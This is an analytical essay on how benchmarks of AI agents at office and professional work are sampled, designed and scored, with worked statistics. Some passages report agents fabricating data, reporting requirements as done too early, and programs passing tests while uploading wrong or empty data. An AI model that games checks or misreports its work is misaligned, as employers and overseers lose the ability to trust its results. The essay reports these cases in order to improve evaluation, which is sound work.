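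The study mainly aimed to compare how people and agents work, and 16 tasks may be enough for that. The researchers recorded 48 human attempts and 64 agent attempts. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design, and finished at least 88% faster at less than a tenth of the cost. But their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data. These were 2025 agents, and a sample of 16 tasks can't show how often current agents would do the same across 287 occupations.

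### The case against sampling the whole economy

The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects the aim of representing the whole economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from fields where the strongest models bring a high return. They conclude that basing a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET is a mistake. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI systems that improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%.

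This is a reasonable choice for tracking progress at the frontier. A developer learns little from a concierge's tasks once every leading model can do them, while hard chip design problems will distinguish strong models for longer. Kan and colleagues also have a point about choosing sectors by GDP, which gave real estate a far larger share of GDPval's tasks than of the wages GDPval covers.

The 12% is not an estimate of how much work AI can do, even in the 11 fields, because Kan and colleagues say they wanted tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. Almost every model scores exactly zero on their finance and legal tasks. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Claude Opus 5.5, which they call the best all-round model, does far better on other benchmarks of professional work.

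| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Work in banking, law and consulting, guided by a survey of professionals | 73.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Experts' long projects with checkable results | 43.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1, hardest tier | Projects on which most earlier agents had a pass rate of zero | 15.8% |
| GDPx | Very hard tasks in 11 fields | 12% or less |

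The fields and marking rules also differ, so selection for difficulty doesn't explain the whole range. But APEX-Agents and GDPx both cover finance and law, and a reader who saw only one benchmark would get a very different idea of what AI can do in those fields than a reader who saw only the other.

The argument for GDPx fails if the aim is to find out how much of the labour market AI affects, because AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of that. If employers paid $20 a month for each of the 1.6 million US bookkeeping clerks to use an AI tool that saved a tenth of their hours, AI companies would earn about $387 million a year. That is about 0.04% of a trillion dollars, but the hours saved would equal the work of about 160,000 clerks. Competition between AI companies could halve the price, and therefore the revenue, without changing the hours saved.

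Kan and colleagues may also be wrong about where the revenue will come from. Their forecast fits how people use agents today, since software accounts for a large share of that use. But GDPx can't be used to test the forecast, because it has no tasks from the industries its makers excluded.

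## Does a benchmark task keep what makes the real task difficult?

A benchmark can cover the right occupations and weight each task correctly, and still mislead if its tasks are easier than the real ones. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on the accounts clerk's three original tasks and weights the results by time. For each discrepancy, the evaluator supplies the relevant page of the ledger, the bank statement for the same week, and the missing amount. The agent finds the cause 80% of the time, compared with 30% when it starts from the firm's own records. Its overall score is (4 × 90 + 4 × 90 + 32 × 80) / 40 = 82%, almost twice the earlier 42%, although the agent and the clerk's week haven't changed.

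### What benchmark makers remove

The clerk spends an average of 96 minutes on a discrepancy, and comparing the two sets of figures probably takes only a small part of that time. The table shows what else the job might involve and how a typical benchmark handles it.

| Part of the work | The clerk's discrepancy | A typical benchmark version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the context | The clerk searches the ledger, old emails and three months of bank statements | The agent gets the two or three files that matter |
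| Unclear goals | The owner says the bank balance "looks off" | The prompt gives the amount and asks for the cause |
| Colleagues and clients | A customer has to confirm which invoice a payment was for | The agent works alone |
| Interruptions | A supplier rings, and payroll is due at noon | Nothing changes until the agent finishes |
| Proprietary systems | The figures are in the firm's ageing accounting package | The figures are in a spreadsheet |
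| Handing over the result | The clerk corrects the ledger and leaves a note for the accountant | The agent submits an answer |

Barres and colleagues call most of what is in the middle column *organisational difficulty*, which comes from having to get information, decisions or approval from elsewhere in the organisation. *Technical difficulty* is what remains when a worker already has all of those. In their example, a human resources employee has to work out some employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may contradict one another, and some of the information may be confidential.

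GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both take their tasks from real professional work, but neither claims to include any of the six organisational features that Barres and colleagues look for.

Unclear goals are hard to test because a client may not know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark of tax work with 50 simulated environments and 1,789 files. In one example, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so delaying the sale past then could be expensive. A benchmark that graded only the answer to her question would have given the agent full marks.

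### Four facts about each task

Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers publish a one-page record with four fields. The table shows the record completed for a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark. The agent has to write a program that uploads a list of users from the file users.csv to a simulation of Amazon's cloud storage.

| Field | Question | File-upload task |
|---|---|---|
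| Represented activity | What kind of work does the task stand for? | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | What materials, tools and role does the agent have, and where in the workflow does it start and stop? | The agent has the file, the login details and a running storage service. It starts from a written request and stops before the program goes into real use |
| Required work product | What does the next person or system need? | A working program, and a stored copy whose rows match users.csv |
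| Evaluated result | What does the grading check? | Whether the program runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

For the first field, Hua and colleagues grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, inspection and record-keeping. The second field is needed because the same activity can involve different work in different settings. Assessing a grant application from selected documents is easier than assessing it from the whole archive, because somebody has already decided which evidence matters.

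Comparing the last two fields shows which requirements the grading misses. Hua and colleagues sort these omissions by where the requirement comes from. If it is stated in the task materials or in the makers' claims about the benchmark, the omission is an *evaluation gap*, and the makers should add a check or narrow their claims. If the requirement comes only from knowing how such work normally continues, the omission is a *scope boundary*. The score is still valid for what the makers claim the benchmark measures, but it provides no evidence about that further work.

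One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The task is to produce a tool that helps a US federal agency assess the risk of giving an applicant a grant. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve and archive the tool. GDPval doesn't claim to test those steps, so leaving them out is a scope boundary. But the instructions require the tool to work for all types of applicant, and the task's public marking scheme doesn't check that it does, which is an evaluation gap.

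OfficeQA Pro is presented as a benchmark of reasoning grounded in US Treasury documents, but it grades only the final number, so a model could get full marks with a memorized answer, without opening a document.

The rule is fair to benchmark makers because it holds them only to what they promised. But it also lets them reduce the number of gaps by promising less. The distinction between a gap and a scope boundary matters less to an employer or a forecaster, since somebody still has to do the work that the benchmark leaves out.

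### Wrong data, passing tests

Hua and colleagues checked that the gap in the file-upload task was real by running the official solution and three deliberately wrong programs. One wrong program uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row of the file, and the third scrambled every email address. All four programs passed all six of the task's tests. They then added a single check that compared the uploaded rows with users.csv, and only the official solution passed.

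They then audited the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, which APEX-SWE calls integration tasks because they connect several software systems. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main output that should match the source data. In 10 they checked only some of it, and in 3 they checked none. An agent could therefore submit altered data and still pass 13 of the 25 tasks.

The worst case may be a task that involves archiving customer support tickets. A program passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the ticket system. It uploaded a file containing only column headings and reported that it had archived no tickets.

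Of the 13 tasks that are not fully checked, 11 produce collections of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produce a single record or value. A test for one ticket number is easy to write, but testing every row of a table is more tedious, and office work involves many tables. If the clerk's cash report were checked the same way, it could pass with correct headings even if the cash amounts were wrong.

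Hua and colleagues ran wrong programs for only two of the 13 tasks and judged the rest by reading the tests. Two team members classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25. A third team member later matched the final classification on all 25, but that agreement means less because the team had already used the same tasks to clarify its definitions.

A pass on these 13 tasks is weak evidence that the right data arrived, which is the main thing an employer would want to know. But an agent that does the job properly also passes, so the audit doesn't show that any agent submitted wrong data, or that APEX-SWE scores are too high by a particular amount.

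### Giving agents less help

An evaluator can measure how much a simplification matters by running the same tasks with and without it. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by cutting GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. Human graders found that GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context.

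That result has limits even for 2025. The researchers used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the win rates aren't comparable with GDPval's main results. They also removed several kinds of help at once, so the result doesn't separate points lost because the prompt didn't specify a format from points lost because the model failed to find the right figures. An expert given the shorter prompt might have guessed the format wrong too.

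*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, September 2026) provides a cleaner test. It reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real firm, and two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company. In one condition, the agent received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other, it could see everything the employee in that job could see, which was 775 files for four of the tasks. The instructions and marking criteria were the same in both conditions. Three agents (Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol) attempted each task repeatedly, for 192 runs in total.

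| | Expert's selection | All the employee's files |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria passed after reading that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |

The agents did worse with all the files because they more often failed to find the evidence. When they did find it, the hundreds of irrelevant files did no visible harm. Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 also shrank from 14.2 percentage points with all the files to 7.7 with the experts' selections, which suggests that much of its advantage was in searching.

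Curated files don't always make a task easier. On a task called "validation defense", agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' selections, perhaps because the experts had left out records that explained the ones they included. When two experts picked files for the same task, switching between their selections changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points, so benchmark scores depend partly on who selects the files.

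The overall difference of 8.7 points is far smaller than in the clerk example, but it comes from restoring only one of the six things in the earlier table. The simulated company had no colleagues to ask, and nothing changed while the agent worked. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6 points, because it is based on only eight tasks from one company.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) has 101 programming assignments in a simulated company, where the 26 colleagues are the main source of difficulty. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report on the benchmark, says that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and that the key requirements for each assignment are spread among six colleagues on average. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests of the new features but fully completed seven and eight of the 101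 assignments.

Xuan also gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but didn't complete a larger share of the assignments. So missing information explains some of the failed tests, but not why the agents so rarely finished an assignment. The agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but didn't ask again, and it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents also reported requirements as done too early, and 31% of those requirements failed their tests.

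### A whole working day

The benchmarks so far give the agent one assignment at a time, but the clerk has several, and part of the job is remembering the cash report while investigating a discrepancy. *AutoBuddy* (2026) presents a design for testing this kind of work, in which the agent must work out what needs doing from an employee's mail, chat and calendar.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on complete workdays. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour day, nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine duties while running a project that involves several departments and includes parts that only colleagues can complete. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities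 without dropping earlier work.

Software checks the business results, the deadlines and any prohibited actions. An agent passes a day only if it completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models tested, 13 passed fewer than 20% of the days.

Passing 39 complete days without supervision is impressive and shows that the best agents can now do much of what GDPval leaves out, but it is still well below what an employer expects of staff. If each day's result were independent, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass all five days of a working week about one time in six (0.696⁵ ≈ 16%).

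The all-or-nothing rule makes the weaker models look worse than they may be. Suppose a day has 20 duties and an agent has the same chance of success on each, independently of the others. An agent that gets 98.2% of its duties right passes about 70% of days, while one that gets 92.3% right passes about 20%. Both might be useful in a job where someone reviews the work each evening. The strict rule suits Wong's question, which is whether an agent can do a day's work correctly without supervision.

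All failures also count the same in the pass rate. An agent that forgets to reply to one routine request fails the day, as does one that completes everything but takes a prohibited action. Because the companies are simulated, 69.6% isn't an estimate of the share of real workdays an agent could handle.

### The case for simpler tasks

Benchmark makers have good reasons to simplify tasks. Realistic settings are expensive. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000 on their eight tasks, including roughly 110 hours of experts' time, not counting pilot runs. At that rate, a benchmark the size of GDPval would cost about $3 million. Automatic grading is also easier when a task ends in one file or one number.

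Simple tasks are also easier to repeat. To compare 18 agents fairly, an evaluator has to put them all in the same situation, but a human colleague who had already answered the same question 17 times would probably answer it differently the 18th time. Evaluators therefore often use language models to play the colleagues. Barres et al. consider it an open question whether these models are valid substitutes for people, and cite *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026), which calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human users. A simulated colleague may be too helpful, or may withhold information in ways no person would. Adding simulated colleagues can therefore make a benchmark look more realistic while introducing a new source of error.

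Simple tasks also make failures easier to explain. If an agent has all the right files and still gets a bank reconciliation wrong, it failed at the reconciliation itself, whereas someone has to read through the record of a nine-hour day to find out why the agent failed. Barres and colleagues accept that holding the organisational setting constant can be essential for measuring technical ability.

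Another objection is that today's workplace may be the wrong standard. Firms arrange work around the people they have, and they could rearrange it around agents. The wholesaler could require customers to put an invoice number on every payment and connect the agent directly to the bank. Many discrepancies would then never arise, and the agent would receive the rest with the relevant records attached, much as it does in the simplified test. *MiniCorp* (2026) simulates a company organised around agents. Each week, agents read a prepared set of company data, message one another and make proposals, and a chief executive decides which to approve. The simulation illustrates what a reorganised firm might look like, but it isn't evidence that real firms are moving that way.

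The objection is strong for forecasts several years ahead. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because people had to change their procedures. A test based on the procedures of 2026 could underestimate what agents will do once firms adapt.

Until firms adapt, though, someone has to do the work that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose the clerk spends 40 minutes collecting the records for a discrepancy and writing clear instructions, then 10 minutes checking the answer. Even an agent that never made a mistake would save only 46 of the 96 minutes, less than the half that Eloundou and colleagues require to count a task as exposed.

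Some difficulties are also easier to remove than others. A firm can replace its old accounting package or put its files in order, but it can't make clients know what they want, and it will probably still want a person to approve large payments. Barres and colleagues expect companies made up entirely of agents to face similar problems, such as working out which agent has the information and which has the authority to decide. They also suggest that faster work could make coordination harder, since people and agents would have to adjust to one another's output more often.

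Evaluators can run the same task in a simple and a realistic version and publish both scores, as Hua and Lian did with files and Xuan did with requirements. τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, found that agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a simulated customer through the steps than when they carried out every step themselves. For the clerk's employer, the 42% score applies to the firm as it is now, and the 82% score would apply if every discrepancy reached the agent with the right papers attached.

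## How many tasks are needed, and how should the results be combined?

The 42% and 82% scores for the clerk's job are calculated as if the agent's success rates were known. But an evaluator has to estimate each rate from a limited number of benchmark tasks, and the estimate can easily be off by 20 percentage points. The evaluator can calculate the size of that error only if they drew the tasks by a known method, which few do.

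### A sampling plan

An evaluator who wants a score to describe real jobs can follow much the same steps as a labour survey:

1. Define the population: whose work, in which country and year, and with which tools. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that the evaluator should explain why this population suits the intended use of the score.
2. Divide it into occupations, and each occupation into O*NET tasks. Record the hours that go to each task, including those the benchmark won't test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have published estimated time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks.
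3. Allocate benchmark tasks roughly in proportion to hours, with extra ones where mistakes would be dangerous.
4. For each O*NET task, draw several task instances at random from records of real work, using many different firms and authors.
5. Run the agent on each instance more than once, under the same conditions.
6. Weight the results back to the population's proportions, and publish the margin of error and the share of hours left untested.

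The evaluator should also record how long each instance took a person and weight the instance by that time, in case the agent solves only the short discrepancies.

### The weighted score

The results combine as follows:

share of work = Σ (E × s × p) / Σ (E × s)

Here *E* is the number of people in an occupation (or their total pay, if the score should represent wages), *s* is the share of their time they spend on an O*NET task, and *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. The sums run over every tested task in every occupation.

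The table works this out for the clerk. All the numbers are illustrative.

| O*NET task | Time share (s) | Instances tested | Passed | Success rate (p) | s × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| Cash report | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| Tracing discrepancies | 0.8 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 24% |
| Total | 1.0 | 60 | 30 | | 42% |

The agent passed half of the 60 instances, but its weighted score is 42%. Employment doesn't affect this score because there is only one occupation. If the population had 1.6 million clerks and 400,000 people in another occupation where the agent scored 80%, the combined score would be (1.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 80) / 2, or about 50%.

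The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by chance, is the square root of

Σ s² × p(1 − p) / n

where *n* is the number of instances tested for each task. For the clerk it is 5.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 54%. Nearly all of the error comes from discrepancies, because they have most of the weight. If the evaluator had tested 20 instances of each task, the total would still be 60 but the standard error would rise to 8.3 points.

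### How precision depends on the number of tasks

For a plain average of n independent tasks with success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%. The table uses GDPval's sample sizes.

| Independent tasks | Where GDPval has this many | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Public tasks for one occupation | 22 points |
| 30 | All tasks for one occupation | 9 points |
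| 220 | All public tasks | 3.4 points |
| 1,320 | Full set | 1.4 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so with 30 tasks the interval is still 36 points wide. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks. An interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 384 tasks. Doing this for each of the 923 occupations with detailed O*NET data would require more than 350,000. A few hundred tasks can give a decent overall score, but precise scores for every occupation are not yet feasible.

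With very few tasks, the usual formula also gives error bars that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests where the true value was known. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. If an agent passes all five tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For that agent, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%.

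In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM 5.2 on GDPval's public tasks, with another AI model as judge. In four of the 44 occupations, including recreation workers, GLM 5.2 won or tied all five tasks. For lawyers it won or tied three of five, and the researchers' 95% interval for that rate runs from 20% to 100%.

### Repeated runs and comparisons

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zeinali and colleagues compared two attempts by GLM 5.2 at each of 220 tasks, and the verdicts matched on 171. Repeating a task reduces this noise but adds no evidence about tasks outside the benchmark.

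Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 points because the results come from only 20 tasks.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much extra runs help when the agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks. Two runs per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited runs cut it by only two thirds.

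To compare two agents, an evaluator should give both the same tasks and analyse the difference on each one. If each agent takes a separate sample of 30 tasks and has a 50% success rate, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of 12.9 percentage points. If they take the same 30 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 9.1 points.

Picking the best of many agents creates another error, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the paper estimates that luck added 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove this inflation, but adding tasks reduces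 it. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take four times as many, or about 2,000.

### Why 220 tasks may be worth fewer

The figures so far assume that each task provides independent evidence. Tasks from one author or firm often share a style, a file format or a level of difficulty, so an agent that passes one is more likely to pass the next. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

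effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ measures how alike results from the same source are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). If the clerk's 40 discrepancies came from four firms, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, they would give about as much information as 14 independent ones (40/2.8).

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing tasks from few sources on existing benchmarks. Forty SWE-bench Verified tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The loss was far greater on a mathematics benchmark whose questions are variants of templates. Scores on 100 questions from ten templates varied by 9.2 points from sample to sample, compared with 2.7 points for 100 questions from 100 templates.

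Results from earlier agents can help an evaluator predict how much precision is lost when tasks share a source. Qiu used ten public SWE-bench submissions to predict this loss for other submissions, and the prediction for a typical submission was within about 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects. Estimating the loss from the new sample alone works badly when there are few sources. A sample from only one source contains no information about how much sources differ.

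If the score is meant to describe work beyond the sampled occupations, each occupation also counts as a source. With five tasks from each of 44 occupations and ρ again at 0.2, GDPval's 220 public tasks would give about as much precision as 122 independent tasks. If the target population is just those 44 occupations, differences between them add no sampling error, because the benchmark includes them all.

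Unequal weights also reduce precision. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size:

effective number of tasks = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where *w* is the weight of each task. Suppose a benchmark has 90 software tasks and ten management tasks, and the evaluator wants each field to count for half. Each software task gets a weight of 0.5/90 and each management task 0.5/10, so the 100 tasks are worth only 36. With 99 software tasks and one management task, they would be worth about four.

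### Rare tasks with serious consequences

The clerk spends 0.1% of the year checking suppliers' new bank details, so a sample of 60 tasks drawn in proportion to hours would probably include none of these checks. The evaluator can still test 30 of them and give them a combined weight of 0.1% in the overall score. Each check then counts about 1/600 as much as a discrepancy. The overall score stays at 42%, and the owner also gets a separate result for the checks.

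Even 30 cases may be too few. If the agent passes all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). With one attempted $50,000 fraud a year, a 10% failure rate would cost the firm $5,000 a year on average, more than twice the cost of all the bad reminder letters. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 passes in a row, each on a different case.

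### Reweighting an existing benchmark

Evaluators can also adjust someone else's benchmark by reweighting its tasks. Each category's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the benchmark. If management accounts for 7% of jobs and 3.5% of the benchmark's tasks, each management task counts double. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies this method to web pages and states its two assumptions, that the population's proportions are known and that the sampled items in each category represent the rest of that category. The second assumption is doubtful for most agent benchmarks, because their makers chose tasks that were hard to complete or easy to grade.

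Zeinali and colleagues reweighted GDPval's public tasks, weighting each economic sector by its share of GDP and dividing that weight among the sector's occupations by employment. GLM 5.2's rate of wins and ties barely changed, from 58.2% with equal weights to 58.0%.

Weighting changes the health care result substantially, which the totals don't show. GLM 5.2 won or tied 20% of the tasks for registered nurses, 60% for pharmacists and 80% for nurse practitioners, an average of 53%. Weighting lowers this to 28% because there are far more registered nurses. Their five tasks carry about four fifths of the weight, so by Kish's formula the 15 health care tasks are only as informative as about seven equally weighted ones. The 95% interval for the weighted figure is 8% to 63%.

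Weighting by sector GDP is also questionable if the aim is to represent labour, because one social worker then counts about five times as much as one software developer.

Reweighting cannot correct for a category with no tasks, because there are no results to weight. Wang and colleagues found that ten of the 23 job families had no tasks in any of the 43 benchmarks they audited. An evaluator who drops those families and rescales the other weights to total 100% assumes that agents do equally well in the dropped and remaining families. GDPval's 44 occupations account for 29.7 million jobs, about 19% of the total in the official wage statistics, so its reweighted score does not describe the other 81%.

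### Bounds for untested work

Instead of guessing how an agent would do on untested work, an evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest scores that fit the results. The agent might fail all of the untested work or succeed at all of it. If *c* is the share of hours the benchmark covers and *p* is the success rate on those hours, then

lowest share = c × p

highest share = c × p + (1 − c)

Suppose the tested tasks cover 40% of hours and the agent succeeds on 70% of them. The share of all hours it could handle lies between 28% and 88%. Sampling error widens this range. If the true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the range becomes 24% to 92%.

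The gap between the bounds always equals the untested share of hours, which is 60 points in this example. More tasks of the same kinds would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't change the gap. Testing another 10% of hours would narrow it by 10 points, whatever the result. Mercor provisionally estimates that existing benchmarks adequately cover only about 10% of US working hours. Even an agent that handled all of those hours perfectly could handle anywhere from 10% to 100% of the total.

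An evaluator can narrow the bounds by making explicit assumptions. If half of the untested hours in the example are physical work that a software agent can't do, the upper bound falls from 88% to 58%. It is riskier to assume that success on many kinds of tested work carries over to the rest. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that passing tests in law, mathematics and coding could reflect either a general ability or several narrow ones that depend on familiar formats and short assignments. An evaluator can check this assumption by leaving out each occupation in turn, predicting its score from the others, and measuring the prediction error.

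### What the tasks cost

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that GDPval's requests cost more than $500,000 to produce, or at least $380 per task. Expert grading adds about a year of full-time work for each model.

The best number of runs per task depends on these costs:

runs per task = √((variance between runs / variance between tasks) × (cost of a task / cost of a run))

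In Miller's example, the variance between runs of the same task is twice the variance between tasks. If a task costs $400 to write and each graded run costs $50, a ratio of 8, the best number of runs per task is √(2 × 8) = 4. With a budget of $60,000, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 for one run on each of 133 tasks and 4.7 for 20 runs on each of 42 tasks. The best number of runs changes if experts have already written the tasks or if software can grade the runs.

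Synthetic tasks are much cheaper. Wan and colleagues had a language model play workers in each occupation and write requests they might send to a chatbot. The requests cover all 2,087 detailed work activities in O*NET and cost less than $1,000. Tests built from them predicted GDPval scores by occupation better than general benchmarks did. However, the generator first looks for the request that would save the worker the most time, so the requests probably over-represent work that suits a chatbot. The researchers also accept that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality. Synthetic tasks may be most useful for finding the occupations where expensive ones are needed.

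Evaluators can save on grading by having an AI model grade every output and experts regrade a random subset. Suppose the model passes 60% of 1,000 outputs, but on the 100 that experts regrade, its pass rate is 8 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting that gap gives a corrected estimate of 52%. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines this kind of correction with reweighting for differences between the test sample and the target population.

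Running only part of a benchmark also saves money. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random subsets often reproduce the full score well but can be unstable from one draw to the next. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) instead picks each task to be as informative as possible about the agent's ability, which usually means a task the agent has an even chance of passing. A plain average over such tasks would drift towards 50%, so the method uses a statistical model to estimate the full score. Both approaches estimate the score on the full benchmark, so their results have all of the benchmark's gaps.

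### Private tasks and new samples

Developers can train on public tasks, so an evaluator should keep most of the pool private, as OpenAI has done with GDPval. If the evaluator chooses at random which tasks to publish, comparing scores on the public and private tasks also provides a check for leaks. If an agent scores 80% on 220 public tasks and 70% on 220 private ones, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points and is hard to attribute to chance.

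The weights can stay public, but they influence what developers work on. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an incentive scheme and calculates the weights that would steer developers towards the most useful improvements. Its formula gives less weight to tasks with noisy results. That may be sensible for steering research, but it would bias an estimate of how much work an agent can do, because noisy tasks can take up just as many hours as other tasks.

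Both the tasks and the weights go out of date as jobs change. An evaluator could replace a quarter of the tasks each year. Running the same agents on the old and new sets would help separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents. Zeinali and colleagues also advise recalculating their results as employment, wages and working practices change.

Publishing scores with both the old and the new weights also helps. Suppose the wholesaler connects its accounts to the bank, and the time spent on discrepancies falls from 32 hours a week to 16. On the three original tasks, the same agent's score rises from 42% to (4 × 90 + 4 × 90 + 16 × 30) / 24 = 50%. If the clerk spends the other 16 hours on new, untested duties, the agent's score for the whole week could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

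## What can benchmark scores tell a forecaster about automation and risk?

The wholesaler's owner wants to know how many hours of clerical work the firm can save, and an economist wants the same figure for the whole country. The time-weighted score of 42% is only a starting point for either estimate. The table applies the next few steps to the clerk's 40-hour week, using illustrative numbers.

| Step | Hours saved a week |
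|---|---|
| The agent succeeds on 42% of the work | 16.8 |
| The clerk checks every result and redoes the failures | 11.5 |
| The agent solves only the half-hour discrepancies | 5.2 |
| A quarter of similar firms use the agent | 1.3 on average |

In the second row, checking takes three minutes for a letter, an hour for the cash report and ten minutes for a discrepancy. Letters and reports then save 2.6 hours each, and discrepancies save 6.3. In the third row, the six discrepancies the agent solves would have taken the clerk only three hours, while checking all 20 takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the owner would do better to leave discrepancies to the clerk. The last row adds adoption, and the saving falls to about 3% of the average clerk's week. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what firms do with the time they save.

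### What a win rate saves

OpenAI did a similar calculation for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who asks a model for a piece of work, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. They call this "try 1 time, then fix it":

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the model's win rate against a human expert, and *H* is the time the task takes without AI. On the 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, so the expected time, *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The speed-up is 404/360, or 1.12 times, compared with about 90 times when only the model's working time is counted.

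The next table changes only the win rate. The 74% is the top result Patwardhan and colleagues reported in their 2026 poster. OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both figures include ties. Today's best models would probably do better. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Win rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 times |
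| 83% | 182 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 154 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

A model needs a win rate of about 28% to save any time. GPT-4o's was 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the experts down. To halve the time, the usual standard for calling a task exposed, a model needs a win rate of about 78%. Beyond that, review takes up most of the remaining time, so how quickly people can check the work matters at least as much to a forecaster as the next few points of win rate.

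These speed-ups depend on several assumptions, worked out here for the 74% result:

- *Ties count as acceptable.* The paper defines *w* as the share of comparisons the model wins outright. If ten of the 74 points are ties and the professional redoes those tasks, the speed-up is 1.56.
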